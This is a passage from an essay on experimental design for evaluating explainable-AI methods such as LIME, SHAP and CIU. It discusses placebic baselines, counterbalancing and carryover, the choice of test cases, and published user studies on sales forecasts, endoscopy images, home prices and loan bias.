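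Confidence scores are a tougher comparison. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024), 139 people judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. They saw the photograph, the correct label and the output of one explanation method, but not the model's own label. They were right about 70% of the time when they saw how confident the model was in its top three guesses, compared with 56% for SHAP, 55% for LIME and the 50% expected from guessing. The task favoured confidence scores, which bear directly on whether a model is right but give no reasons. Still, if people say "I understand" as often after seeing a confidence score as after seeing a chart, the reasons in the chart are probably not persuading them.

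Trust may work similarly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which explanations had no significant effect on trust beyond that of confidence scores alone. For a sales forecast, the model's typical error might serve the same purpose as a confidence score. Both groups would need to see it so that they differ only in whether they get an explanation.

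In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added SHAP values, performance figures and written explanations to a forecast in steps. To test the written explanation, they compared the full set with the same set minus the text. Their judges were language models, so the results are not evidence about people, but researchers could use the same design with human participants.

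### Empty explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Eiband and colleagues summarise. A researcher asked people at a library copier to let them go first. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher gave a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

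Eiband and colleagues wrote similar sentences for their nutrition app. The placebic version asked for the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the real version said the algorithm would use them to calculate calorie and nutritional needs. Eight of the ten people who read the placebic version felt they had understood the algorithm, compared with two of the ten who read nothing (see the table above). The placebic version may also have affected choices. Participants were planning meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

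Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and described their results without testing them statistically. They suggested that later studies include a placebic condition to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given any explanation at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study using chess puzzles, also proposed placebic explanations as a better baseline than no explanation.

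The same team then ran a larger experiment with both baselines. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. All participants saw the right answer after each of ten practice problems. One group of 63 saw nothing else. A second group also read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The third group read an informative one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more problems without explanations.

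On those test problems, the average error was 2.52 years with informative explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebic ones. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group. Compared with the no-explanation group, its average error was not significantly lower, but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. In the final survey, people who had seen explanations rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better," which is close to the question Saluja and colleagues asked. The informative group agreed somewhat more than the placebic group, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.09). The no-explanation group did not rate these statements because it had seen no explanations.

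So the test distinguished useful explanations from empty ones, but asking people whether the explanations had helped did not do so reliably. Their answers were still somewhat informative, because people who said the explanations had helped more tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues think people felt helped because they had done well, whatever explanation they had read. The explanations were hand-written sentences about how to solve a problem, so the result may not apply to charts of feature attributions.

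A placebic explanation shouldn't be nonsense. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A random chart could therefore do worse than no chart and make LIME or SHAP look good by comparison. Shymanski and colleagues also consider random or false explanations generally inappropriate as a baseline.

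For the sales forecasts, a placebic explanation could be "The model calculated this forecast from the meeting figures in the table." To match the look of LIME, a researcher could instead draw bars for five of the input values, which participants can already see in the table. The bars would need a clear label, because participants who mistook them for effects on the forecast would get a false explanation instead of an empty one.

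### Could anyone have known the best answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can't say people decided badly unless the experiment gave them enough information to work out the best decision. They later published the argument as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

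Their standard is a perfectly rational participant, who starts with what the experiment says about how often each outcome occurs, updates this using the information on the screen, and picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$a_{opt} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\, S(a, \theta)$$

Here *θ* is the unknown outcome, *q*(*θ*) is its probability given everything the participant has seen, and *S*(*a*, *θ*) is the score for taking action *a* when the outcome is *θ*. If participants can't work out *q* or don't know *S*, they have no best answer to find.

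One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. Under these rules, booking is better only when the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Someone who doesn't know the rules might reasonably book whenever a delay is less likely than not. At a 40% chance of delay, that person would book, and the researchers would wrongly count that choice as poor reasoning.

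Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. The standard applied to the tasks in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

The argument doesn't apply to the other seven studies because they asked only about perceptions or personal taste. Likewise, it doesn't apply to a yes/no survey of reported comprehension. Such a survey has no outcome to predict and no score, so participants can't fail it, and researchers can't conclude from it that participants understood correctly. The argument applies in full once a survey adds questions with right answers, since somebody who reads the chart perfectly must be able to find those answers.

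Part of the argument still applies to questions that have no right answer. Hullman and colleagues warn that when a task is vague, participants interpret it differently and their responses stop being comparable. "Understand the prediction" is vague enough that one person may say yes after spotting the longest bar, while another may say no because they don't know how the model weighs its inputs. Such different interpretations could explain some of the large differences between people in the same group in 2021.

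In the 2021 survey, a perfect reasoner in the no-explanation group would have answered no, because nothing on the screen would have shown them how the model got from its inputs to the forecast. Participants in that group almost always answered no. They may have been judging their situation accurately, in which case the low count of yes answers was close to inevitable. A perfect reasoner with a LIME chart could have answered yes or no, depending on how much they thought "understanding" required.

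Hullman and colleagues accept some comparisons made with vague tasks. If researchers randomly assign people to conditions and one group does better, they can still conclude that the condition caused the difference. The same reasoning would support a yes/no survey that asked every group the same question. Saluja and colleagues asked their groups different questions and reported no random assignment, so their results are weak evidence that the condition caused any difference.

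### Why ask about reported comprehension at all?

Despite these problems, researchers should keep the yes/no question alongside a test, because what people think they understand affects what they do. Someone who feels lost may ask for help or ignore the model, while someone who feels sure may stop checking. A person who says yes and then fails the test is more worrying than one who says no and fails, and a researcher can tell them apart only by asking both kinds of question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study of 316 people that combined a test with ratings of the statement "This explanation is easy to understand".

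A "no" can also be useful without a test. If most participants say no to the same case, that case or its chart probably needs fixing, and their comments may show why. The complaints about dots and decimals in the 2021 survey were useful in this way, even though the main comparison was flawed.

Some evidence links reported comprehension to trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from LIME, SHAP and other methods, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The written explanations raised reported comprehension by 0.35 points and reported trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. In a statistical analysis, part of the gain in trust appeared to come through the gain in reported comprehension. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood the charts correctly, so some of the extra trust may have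 come from people who had misread them.

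## Should each participant answer both with and without explanations?

Participants in the 2021 sales survey gave widely different answers even when they saw the same charts. If one group had included a few more people who say yes easily, its charts would have looked better than they were. A within-subject design reduces this problem because each person answers both with and without explanations. The researcher studies the difference between the two sets of answers, so someone who says yes to everything contributes a difference of zero.

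### What a within-subject comparison gains

Suppose that scores have the same variance in both conditions, and let *ρ* be the correlation between a person's score with explanations and the same person's score without them. To estimate the effect equally precisely, a between-subjects study needs more people by a factor of

$$\frac{N_{\text{between}}}{N_{\text{within}}} = \frac{2}{1-\rho}$$

If the two scores are unrelated, the factor is 2, because each person supplies two scores instead of one. A correlation of 0.5 makes it 4, and a correlation of 0.75 makes it 8. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), an overview of such designs in economics, likewise reports that between-subjects studies sometimes need four to eight times as many people. However, each participant does twice as much work, and the formula holds only if the first condition doesn't affect answers in the second.

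List also argues that researchers too often report only the average effect. With two scores per person, they can look at how many people the explanations helped and how many they confused. An average gain of zero could mean that the explanations did nothing, or that they helped half the participants and misled the rest. A between-subjects study can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because each participant answers either with explanations or without them.

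### What can go wrong

During a study, participants get faster and learn what kind of case to expect, which raises their later scores, or they get tired and stop reading, which lowers them. If everyone sees the explanations second, either change looks like an effect of the explanations.

Participants who answer both with and without explanations can also guess the study's purpose more easily. Someone who judges ten forecasts without a chart and then ten with one, answering the same question about understanding each time, will probably realise that the researchers want to know whether the chart helps. A participant who never sees a chart has far fewer clues.

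Seeing both conditions can even change what an answer means. List describes a 2005 experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman whose lie about a car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Only 18% of those who read both versions said the same of the $250 lie, presumably because it looked minor beside the $1,000 one. Similarly, a forecast without a chart may seem acceptable until a participant has seen one with a chart.

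Gneezy's result is an example of carryover, the effect of an earlier condition on answers given in a later one. List considers the assumption of no carryover the hardest to defend in most within-subject designs. It is easiest to defend when participants don't notice that anything has changed. In one of List's own studies, sports card dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment bargained with male and female buyers. Researchers can't hide the change in a survey about explanations, because participants will notice when a chart appears or disappears.

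### Why carryover is lopsided

Researchers often address practice and fatigue effects by counterbalancing, where half of the participants take the conditions in one order and half in the other. This works well if each condition affects the next one equally. Explanations don't meet this requirement because participants may remember what they learned from them. After seeing ten SHAP charts for the sales model, a participant may have noticed that meetings with top clients usually matter, and can use that knowledge when the charts are gone. Someone who starts without charts has no such knowledge to carry forward.

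Suppose people score 4 out of 10 on a comprehension test without explanations, and explanations add 2 points. Practice adds 1 point to whichever half people do second. People who have explanations only in the first half also score 1 point higher in the second half because of what the explanations taught them.

| Order | First half | Second half | Apparent effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
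| No explanation, then explanation | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Explanation, then no explanation | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The true effect is 2 points, but neither order gives that result. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5, which is closer but still too low. In general, if *e* is the true effect and *c* is the extra carryover from explanations, the average is *e* − *c*/2, so counterbalancing removes the practice effect but only half of the carryover.

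For reported comprehension, *c* could also be negative. Participants used to charts may feel lost without them and answer "no" more often than if they had never seen one. The averaged result would then exaggerate the benefit of explanations. Researchers can rarely predict the sign of *c*.

In the first half of the example, people who start with explanations score 6 and people who start without them score 4, which gives the correct difference of 2. List points out that the first period of a within-subject experiment is itself a between-subjects experiment and remains usable even if carryover spoils the second period. This works only if some participants start in each condition.

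### The endoscopy study

Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, gave everyone the no-explanation condition first. All four authors had also worked on the sales survey, but this study used images and a task with right answers. Participants had to say whether images from capsule endoscopy, in which a small camera films the inside of the gut, showed bleeding. The researchers had trained a neural network to do the same task, and it classified 98.6% of the 354 images they had held back to check it correctly.

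The study compared LIME and SHAP with a third method, contextual importance and utility (CIU). CIU varies one feature while keeping the others fixed and records how far the output moves. Suppose changing a loan applicant's debts can move the probability of default anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The importance of debts is then 0.5, because this range covers half of the full range from 0 to 1. If the current probability is 0.6, the utility is 0.8, because 0.6 lies 80% of the way from 0.2 to 0.7. Kary Främling, who developed CIU, co-wrote the study, and the team predicted that CIU would do better than both LIME and SHAP.

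For these images, LIME and CIU drew yellow outlines around the areas that supported a classification. SHAP coloured supporting areas green and opposing areas red, once for "bleeding" and once for "not bleeding". As in the sales survey, the explanations differed in how they looked as well as in what the methods calculated.

The 60 participants came from a university environment and were not medical professionals. Each of the three groups of 20 worked with one explanation method under a researcher's supervision. Participants first studied four images with the model's output to learn what bleeding looked like. They then judged 16 new images without help, and judged the same 16 again with explanations but without the model's answer. Finally, they looked at 12 more images with explanations and said whether each explanation was correct.

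| Measure | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly without explanations, mean out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| The same images with explanations, mean out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Median without explanations | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Median with explanations | 14.5 | 15 | 16 |
| p-value for the change in the mean | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Explanations judged correctly, mean out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
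| Mean satisfaction (0–5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Said they understood the explanations, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Mean time for the whole study, in minutes | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. For two of the methods, the median moved in the opposite direction from the mean, which rose slightly with LIME and fell with SHAP. With explanations, the SHAP group had a median score of 15 and a mean of 13.40, so its lower-scoring half averaged below 12. SHAP may have confused some people badly while most coped well, but the published figures don't show how each person's score changed.

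Average scores rose in two of the three groups, but this is too weak to support Knapič and colleagues' conclusion that people decide better with explanations. They tested the changes as if different people had provided the two sets of scores, which loses much of the precision of a within-subject design. A paired test, which uses each person's own change, might have detected smaller effects. But even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret because of how they arranged the study.

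### What a second look could have done

Everyone saw the explanations second, on images they had already judged. On the second look, some participants may have spotted a patch of blood they had missed before, and they might have done so even without the yellow outline. This could account for all of the CIU group's gain, which was only 0.60 images. Others may have remembered their first answer and repeated it without studying the explanation, which would have hidden a real benefit. The decline in the SHAP group could reflect confusing charts or tiredness, since that group took about seven minutes longer than the others.

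Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies had the same fixed order, and so do some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, radiologists always read mammograms without the software first. The researchers acknowledged that people may do better the second time because they recall the images, but did not expect this to cause much bias, partly because the radiologists read quickly. In the more recent *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays without software and then with it in the same sitting. The paper states that the analysis did not control for repeated exposure or reading order.

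In the endoscopy study, a fourth group could have shown whether the CIU outlines caused the gain by judging the 16 images twice without any explanations. If that group had also gained 0.60 images, the gain could not have been attributed to the outlines.

The fixed order is less of a problem for comparing methods. All three groups saw the same images twice, so a second look should have helped them about equally, and researchers can compare their gains. CIU gained 0.60 images and SHAP lost 0.65, a difference of 1.25. Knapič and colleagues instead compared the groups' scores with explanations, where CIU was ahead of SHAP by 1.50 (p = 0.07). But the CIU group was ahead by 0.25 before anybody saw an explanation. Nearly half of CIU's 0.75 lead over LIME also existed before the explanations. The no-explanation scores are therefore a useful baseline for comparing methods, even though researchers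 can't use them to tell whether explanations helped.

Scores near the maximum are a separate problem. Participants got about 14 of the 16 images right without explanations, so no explanation could have raised the average by much more than two. With CIU, at least 11 of the 20 participants got every image right, so the test could not detect any further benefit to them. Harder images would have left more room for explanations to help or mislead.

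The task may also have been a poor match for the explanations. The model was so accurate that participants would probably have scored close to 16 out of 16 by copying its answers. An outline only hints at the model's answer. The study therefore measured how well people can use an explanation as a clue to whether a picture contains blood, not how well they understand why the model classified the picture as it did.

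### Judging whether an explanation is correct

The final phase came closer to testing comprehension. Five of the 12 explanations were wrong, and participants had to say which. Somebody who answered "correct" every time would have scored 7. The averages for LIME (8.85) and SHAP (8.65, though given elsewhere in the paper as 8.47) were less than two points above that. The CIU average of 10.25 was significantly higher than the LIME average (p = 0.018) but not the SHAP average (p = 0.073). However, the team tested seven hypotheses, and the difference between CIU and LIME would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

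This phase used new images, so remembering earlier answers couldn't help participants. It was also a purely between-subjects comparison, because each group judged only its own method's explanations.

A high score here still doesn't necessarily mean that participants understood the model. They could usually see where the blood was, and could call an explanation correct if the outline surrounded it. An outline that accurately showed the model relying on something irrelevant, such as a reflection, would have looked wrong to them. CIU may have scored well partly because its wrong explanations were easier to spot.

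### Satisfaction and reported comprehension

Participants rated their satisfaction after the second round of judgments, and LIME's average of 2.00 was significantly lower than the averages for SHAP and CIU. In the sales survey, LIME had received slightly higher satisfaction ratings than SHAP, so the ranking depends on the data and the display.

At the end, participants said whether they had understood the explanations. Sixteen of 20 said yes for LIME and 16 for SHAP, although satisfaction with the two methods differed by 1.2 points. Most people in every group thought they understood, even though the LIME and SHAP groups were mediocre at recognising wrong explanations. The researchers asked this question only once, after both conditions, so the within-subject design did not provide a no-explanation baseline for reported comprehension.

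Knapič and colleagues also checked whether people who felt satisfied or said they understood had judged more images correctly:

| Correlation with images judged correctly | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Said they understood | −0.38 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

In the SHAP group, people who did better were more satisfied and more likely to say they understood, but in the LIME group, people who did better were less satisfied. Knapič and colleagues suggest that LIME's most successful users recognised that it could have supported them better. Perhaps people who could easily see the bleeding themselves also noticed when an outline missed it.

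I would be wrong to build much on either pattern.

Only four people in each of these two groups said they had not understood, so the correlations with understanding depend heavily on how those few scored. Five of the 42 correlations reported in the paper were significant, and about two would be expected to reach significance by chance alone.

### A counterbalanced design

A better study would show each case to each person only once. The researcher divides the cases into two sets, A and B, matched for difficulty, and randomly assigns participants to four groups of equal size:

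| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, no explanation | Set B, explanation |
| 2 | Set B, no explanation | Set A, explanation |
| 3 | Set A, explanation | Set B, no explanation |
| 4 | Set B, explanation | Set A, no explanation |

Each participant answers both with and without explanations but sees a different set of cases in each condition, so nobody can recall an earlier answer to the same case. Each set appears equally often with and without explanations, so a slightly easier set favours neither condition. Each condition comes first for half of the participants, which balances the effects of practice and fatigue.

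For the sales forecasts, each set might contain ten months. Participants would answer the same question after every case, and the software would shuffle the cases within each half. Participants should see instructions for reading the chart only when the explanations begin. Otherwise, groups 1 and 2 would know from the start that they were missing something. List similarly recommends hiding later conditions until participants reach them.

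The researcher can then check for carryover by estimating the effect of explanations separately in each half. In the invented example above, the difference between people with and without explanations is 2 points in the first half (6 against 4) and 1 point in the second (7 against 6). The gap between these estimates is the carryover. Both estimates come from comparing different people, so carryover is easy to miss in a small study. The researcher should decide before collecting data whether the main result will come from both halves or only from the first.

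Medical researchers use similar designs. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers examined 30 prostate scans, half with AI and half without. Four weeks later, they read the same scans with the conditions swapped. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight readers also saw every case in both conditions. The researchers counterbalanced the conditions, shuffled the cases for each reader and left at least eight weeks between sessions.

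Such gaps help people forget particular scans, but are less effective at making them forget what explanations taught them about a model. A participant may forget the forecast for December 2018 and still remember that client meetings usually matter. In drug trials, researchers can set the gap by how long the drug stays in the blood, but as List notes, behavioural experiments have no comparable measure. Long gaps also give participants more chances to drop out.

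Counterbalancing is more convincing when every condition includes an explanation. In a pilot study of LIMEtree, a variant of LIME that explains several possible classifications with one decision tree, eight people saw both methods, unnamed and in random order. They answered questions such as whether the presence of a cat in an image made the model more or less confident that the image contained a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, even though they all found LIME easy and LIMEtree difficult.

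Random order stopped practice from systematically favouring either method, but with only eight people it may not have balanced the orders. If a coin toss decides each person's order, the split is exactly four and four only 27% of the time, and it is six and two or more uneven 29% of the time. Assigning exactly four people to each order would avoid this. Participants in the pilot also answered similar questions from intuition alone, always before seeing the explanations. That was sensible, because the explanations would have influenced any answers given afterwards.

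To compare LIME, SHAP and no explanation within the same people, a researcher could use a Latin square, in which each condition appears once in each position:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation | LIME | SHAP |
| 2 | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
| 3 | SHAP | No explanation | LIME |

This needs three matched sets of cases, and the researcher should rotate the sets as well. Two of the three groups still answer without explanations after seeing charts, so the lopsided carryover remains. LIME and SHAP also use red for opposite effects, so one chart can interfere with the other unless the researcher draws both in the same colours and format.

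### When separate groups are safer

Between-subjects designs are safer when the explanations teach participants something that applies to later cases. This is likely with tabular data, where the same few features appear in every case. It is less likely when the cases have little in common, as with photographs of unrelated objects, although participants can still learn something general about the model, such as that it relies on the background.

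Separate groups are also safer when the main outcome is a yes/no answer about understanding. Participants can easily adjust such an answer to fit what they think the researchers expect, and seeing both conditions may change what they count as understanding. Answers to questions that have a correct answer are harder to adjust, though what participants learn during the study is more likely to affect them. People who have never seen an explanation are the most relevant participants for studying how people would respond to a model that comes without explanations.

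Having each participant answer only with or only without explanations requires a larger sample. Online recruitment makes this manageable for lay participants, but a study with control room operators or doctors may have only a dozen people available. A counterbalanced design may then be the only practical choice, and the first-half comparison will be too imprecise to be a reliable check.

There is a useful compromise in which everyone starts without explanations. The researcher then randomly assigns people either to see explanations or to continue without them, using new cases in both groups:

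| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | No explanation | Explanation |
| Comparison | No explanation | No explanation |

The estimated effect of the explanation is the explanation group's gain minus the comparison group's gain. In the invented example, the explanation group rises from 4 to 7 and the comparison group rises from 4 to 5 through practice, so the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the true effect. Each person's first score serves as a baseline, and nobody has to answer without an explanation after seeing one. Yao's misinformation experiment had a similar structure, with before-and-after judgments and a condition without AI advice.

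This design needs more people than a fully within-subject one, because the final comparison is between groups. People in the explanation group could also still notice that a chart has appeared and guess why. A third group with empty explanations would help, because its participants would notice a change too.

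## Which cases should participants see?

Dividing cases into matched sets makes a comparison fair, but the results still depend on which cases the researcher chooses. Almost any explanation would look clear for ten loan applicants with obvious reasons for refusal, but a good explanation could look confusing if the applicants were borderline.

### How many cases

Saluja and colleagues showed every participant the same ten months. A fixed set lets researchers see which case confused the most people, but the result may hold only for those ten cases, and recruiting more people won't help. Suppose a researcher compares clear cases with borderline ones, using *k* of each. Cases of the same kind also vary in difficulty, with a standard deviation of σ. Even with unlimited participants, the luck of which cases the researcher picked gives the difference between the two kinds a standard error of

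$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

If σ is 2 points on a ten-point test, the standard error is 2.8 points with one case of each kind and 1 point with eight of each.

Researchers can also draw cases from a large pool. The user study in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which tested explanations of image classifiers, used 150 photographs. Each of the 43 participants judged 20 heatmaps in random order, five from each of four explanation methods. With so many photographs, a few unusual ones would be unlikely to determine the overall result. However, each photograph received only about six judgments on average, too few to show which photographs people found confusing.

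With only a few cases, one condition can get the easier ones by chance, which biases the comparison. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to rate their mental effort on five cases without SHAP charts and five different cases with them. Two of the SHAP cases took significantly less effort than the others, so the researchers left both out of the comparison. This kept two easy cases from inflating SHAP's results, but it could also have removed a real benefit of the charts. Every student saw those two cases with charts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the cases or the charts had reduced the effort.

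### How close to the decision boundary

A classifier usually calculates a probability for each class and picks the highest. The decision boundary is where it switches from one class to another, usually at 50% when there are two classes. Near the boundary, features often push the prediction in opposite directions. If a SHAP chart starts at 50% and has bars of +30 and +10 percentage points, a reader can tell the outcome from the colours alone, but if the bars are +30 and −28, the reader has to compare their lengths.

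Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested whether this distance affects comprehension. Their 46 participants had technical backgrounds and experience in machine learning or data science, though 34 had no experience with explanation methods. The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to LIME and 22 to SHAP. Without a no-explanation condition, the experiment could compare the two methods but couldn't show whether either improved comprehension.

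The model was a neural network that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high price, using five features such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. Participants saw the features only as F1 to F5, with every value rescaled to between 0 and 1.

In the first assignment, participants studied explanations of three homes that the model had classed as low-price. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about each of two new homes, C1 and C2. One question asked which two features most influenced the low-price class, and another asked how the value of F1 affected the probability of that class. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1 and "I do not know" scored 0. The model had correctly classed both homes as low-price, but C2 was closer to the boundary.

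| Mean comprehension score | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| C1, further from the boundary | 5.42 | 8.18 |
| C2, nearer the boundary | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Both cases | 11.42 | 13.73 |

The overall difference between the methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The SHAP group's fall from 8.18 to 5.55 was statistically significant, while the LIME group's small rise was not. Jalali and colleagues concluded that SHAP explanations are harder to understand for cases near the boundary. But participants answered the questions about both C1 and C2 from the same three explanations, so the result concerns how well people apply what they learned to a borderline case, not how well they read that case's own chart.

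Each distance also had only one case. C1 and C2 differed in their feature values as well as in the model's confidence, and any of these differences could have made C2 harder for the SHAP group. If σ is 2 points, as in the example above, a gap of 2.6 points between two cases would not be unusual.

Everyone also answered C1 first. After the first assignment, the researchers asked 20 people which case was harder, and 15 chose C1. One said they hadn't known how to use the charts for C1 but found it clear for C2. None of the 15 answered the C2 questions correctly, which probably means each got at least one wrong. They had become more comfortable with the charts without becoming accurate, and researchers who asked only "Did you understand?" might have recorded C2 as the easier case.

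If practice did help with C2, being close to the boundary may have lowered the SHAP group's score by more than 2.6 points, and it may also have lowered the LIME group's score by an amount that practice offset. If people were tired by then, the boundary may have had a smaller effect. Showing C2 first to half of each group would have helped to separate these effects, and using several cases at each distance from the boundary would have helped even more.

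The intended use of the model sometimes determines how close cases should be to its decision boundary. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's system automatically approves or rejects most transactions and sends only uncertain ones to analysts, so the researchers used only uncertain cases. Results from clear frauds would have revealed little about the analysts' job. A survey of people's general understanding of a model also needs clear cases.

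A model that forecasts a number, such as the sales model, has no decision boundary. A researcher could instead choose cases that vary in how far the forecast is from an average month and how large its error was.

### Examples of the model's mistakes

Jalali and colleagues next asked people to predict the model's output for two more homes, T1 and T2. The model had misclassified both, labeling a medium-price home as low and a high-price home as medium. Participants first used explanations of three homes, one from each price class. In the third assignment, they answered the same questions about T1 and T2 using explanations of misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, which show how a change in the input changes the output.

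| Predictions of the model's output | LIME, before | LIME, after | SHAP, before | SHAP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 31 | 15 | 23 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| "I do not know" | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Before seeing the extra examples, the SHAP group predicted correctly 34% of the time and the LIME group 42%. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%. After seeing the examples, the SHAP group was correct 52% of the time and the LIME group 65%. The number of people who correctly identified both the true price class and the model's mistaken output also rose, from 7 to 12 with SHAP and from 4 to 15 with LIME.

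Jalali and colleagues concluded that misclassified and counterfactual examples help people predict the model, but reusing T1 and T2 makes this hard to establish. People had already thought about both homes, and no group tried them a second time without the extra examples. The examples also showed people that the model makes mistakes, which was a useful hint because it had misclassified both test homes. The model had put both one class too low, so anyone who learned to guess lower would have scored well. New test homes, some classified correctly and some not, would have prevented these problems.

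The evidence for SHAP is also weaker than the published p-value of 0.030 suggests. The researchers removed each person's overall level from the scores before testing the gain. The published figures imply that the researchers then compared the two rounds as if they came from different people, which makes the change look more certain than it is. An ordinary paired test would give a p-value of about 0.13 for SHAP. The LIME gain and the SHAP group's earlier fall between C1 and C2 would both remain significant.

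LIME users agreed that seeing misclassified homes made them more confident in their answers, but six SHAP users said that this information confused them more.

### Cases with a known answer

To find out whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, researchers need to know which outputs are mistakes. Malhi and colleagues, in the loan experiment they published as a Springer chapter in 2020, made sure of this by inventing the data. They generated 10,000 applications with random ages, incomes, assets, types of employment, genders and loan sizes, and used simple rules to decide each one. The rules refused

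- anyone under 18;
- loans above €10,000 to people earning less than €20,000;
- loans above €400,000 to people without a permanent job;
- any loan above €500,000.

Two further rules refused people with few or negative assets, but they never applied because every invented applicant had at least €100,000. The rules approved everyone else. The researchers then added the bias by refusing 80% of applicants listed as "female" or "other" before applying the rules. A model trained on these decisions learned the bias along with the rules.

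Four of the 15 recommendations that each participant saw were biased, and nobody heard about the bias until the end.

| Decisions | No explanation (20 people) | LIME (25 people) | SHAP (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode a biased recommendation | 60% | 63% | 71% |
| Followed an unbiased recommendation | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| All correct decisions | 62% | 67% | 72% |

SHAP came first and LIME second on both kinds of recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest two-sided p-value was 0.13, for SHAP against no explanation on the unbiased recommendations. Four biased cases also make a coarse test, because each person's score on them can only be a whole number from 0 to 4. (One of the chapter's tables swaps the average numbers of the two kinds of error, though later tables have them right.)

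The researchers knew the right answers, but the participants couldn't work them out because they never saw the rules. Under those rules, a permanent employee earning €21,000 a year could borrow €490,000. A sensible person might refuse that loan, and the analysis would count the refusal as an error. This may be why people without explanations rejected 37% of the unbiased recommendations. Hullman and colleagues object to tasks where participants can't find the best answer, and their objection applies here.

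Participants could also override a biased recommendation without noticing the bias. All three groups rated income the most important factor in their decisions and gender the least. Someone who ignored the model and approved anyone with a good income could have overridden most of the biased refusals. Malhi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have ignored the recommendations and explanations and relied on their own assumptions.

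Showing participants a matched pair lets them see a model's bias directly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, on 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Their loan model used real census records and was more likely to approve men than women. Each participant saw three men, three women and one pair, a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature but received different recommendations. Participants could recognise that difference as unfair without knowing any lending rules. Using real records also avoids impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate and a long career.

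### Balanced cases or realistic ones?

Most useful models are right most of the time, so a small random sample of cases may contain no mistakes. Showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions ensures that participants see mistakes, but they then see the model fail far more often than it normally does.

Two fraud studies suggest how much the choice of cases can matter. Jesus and colleagues selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but kept the actual fraud rate of 15%.

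| Analysts' accuracy | Half fraudulent (2021) | 15% fraudulent (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 77% |
| Data and model score | 51% | 82% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 83% |
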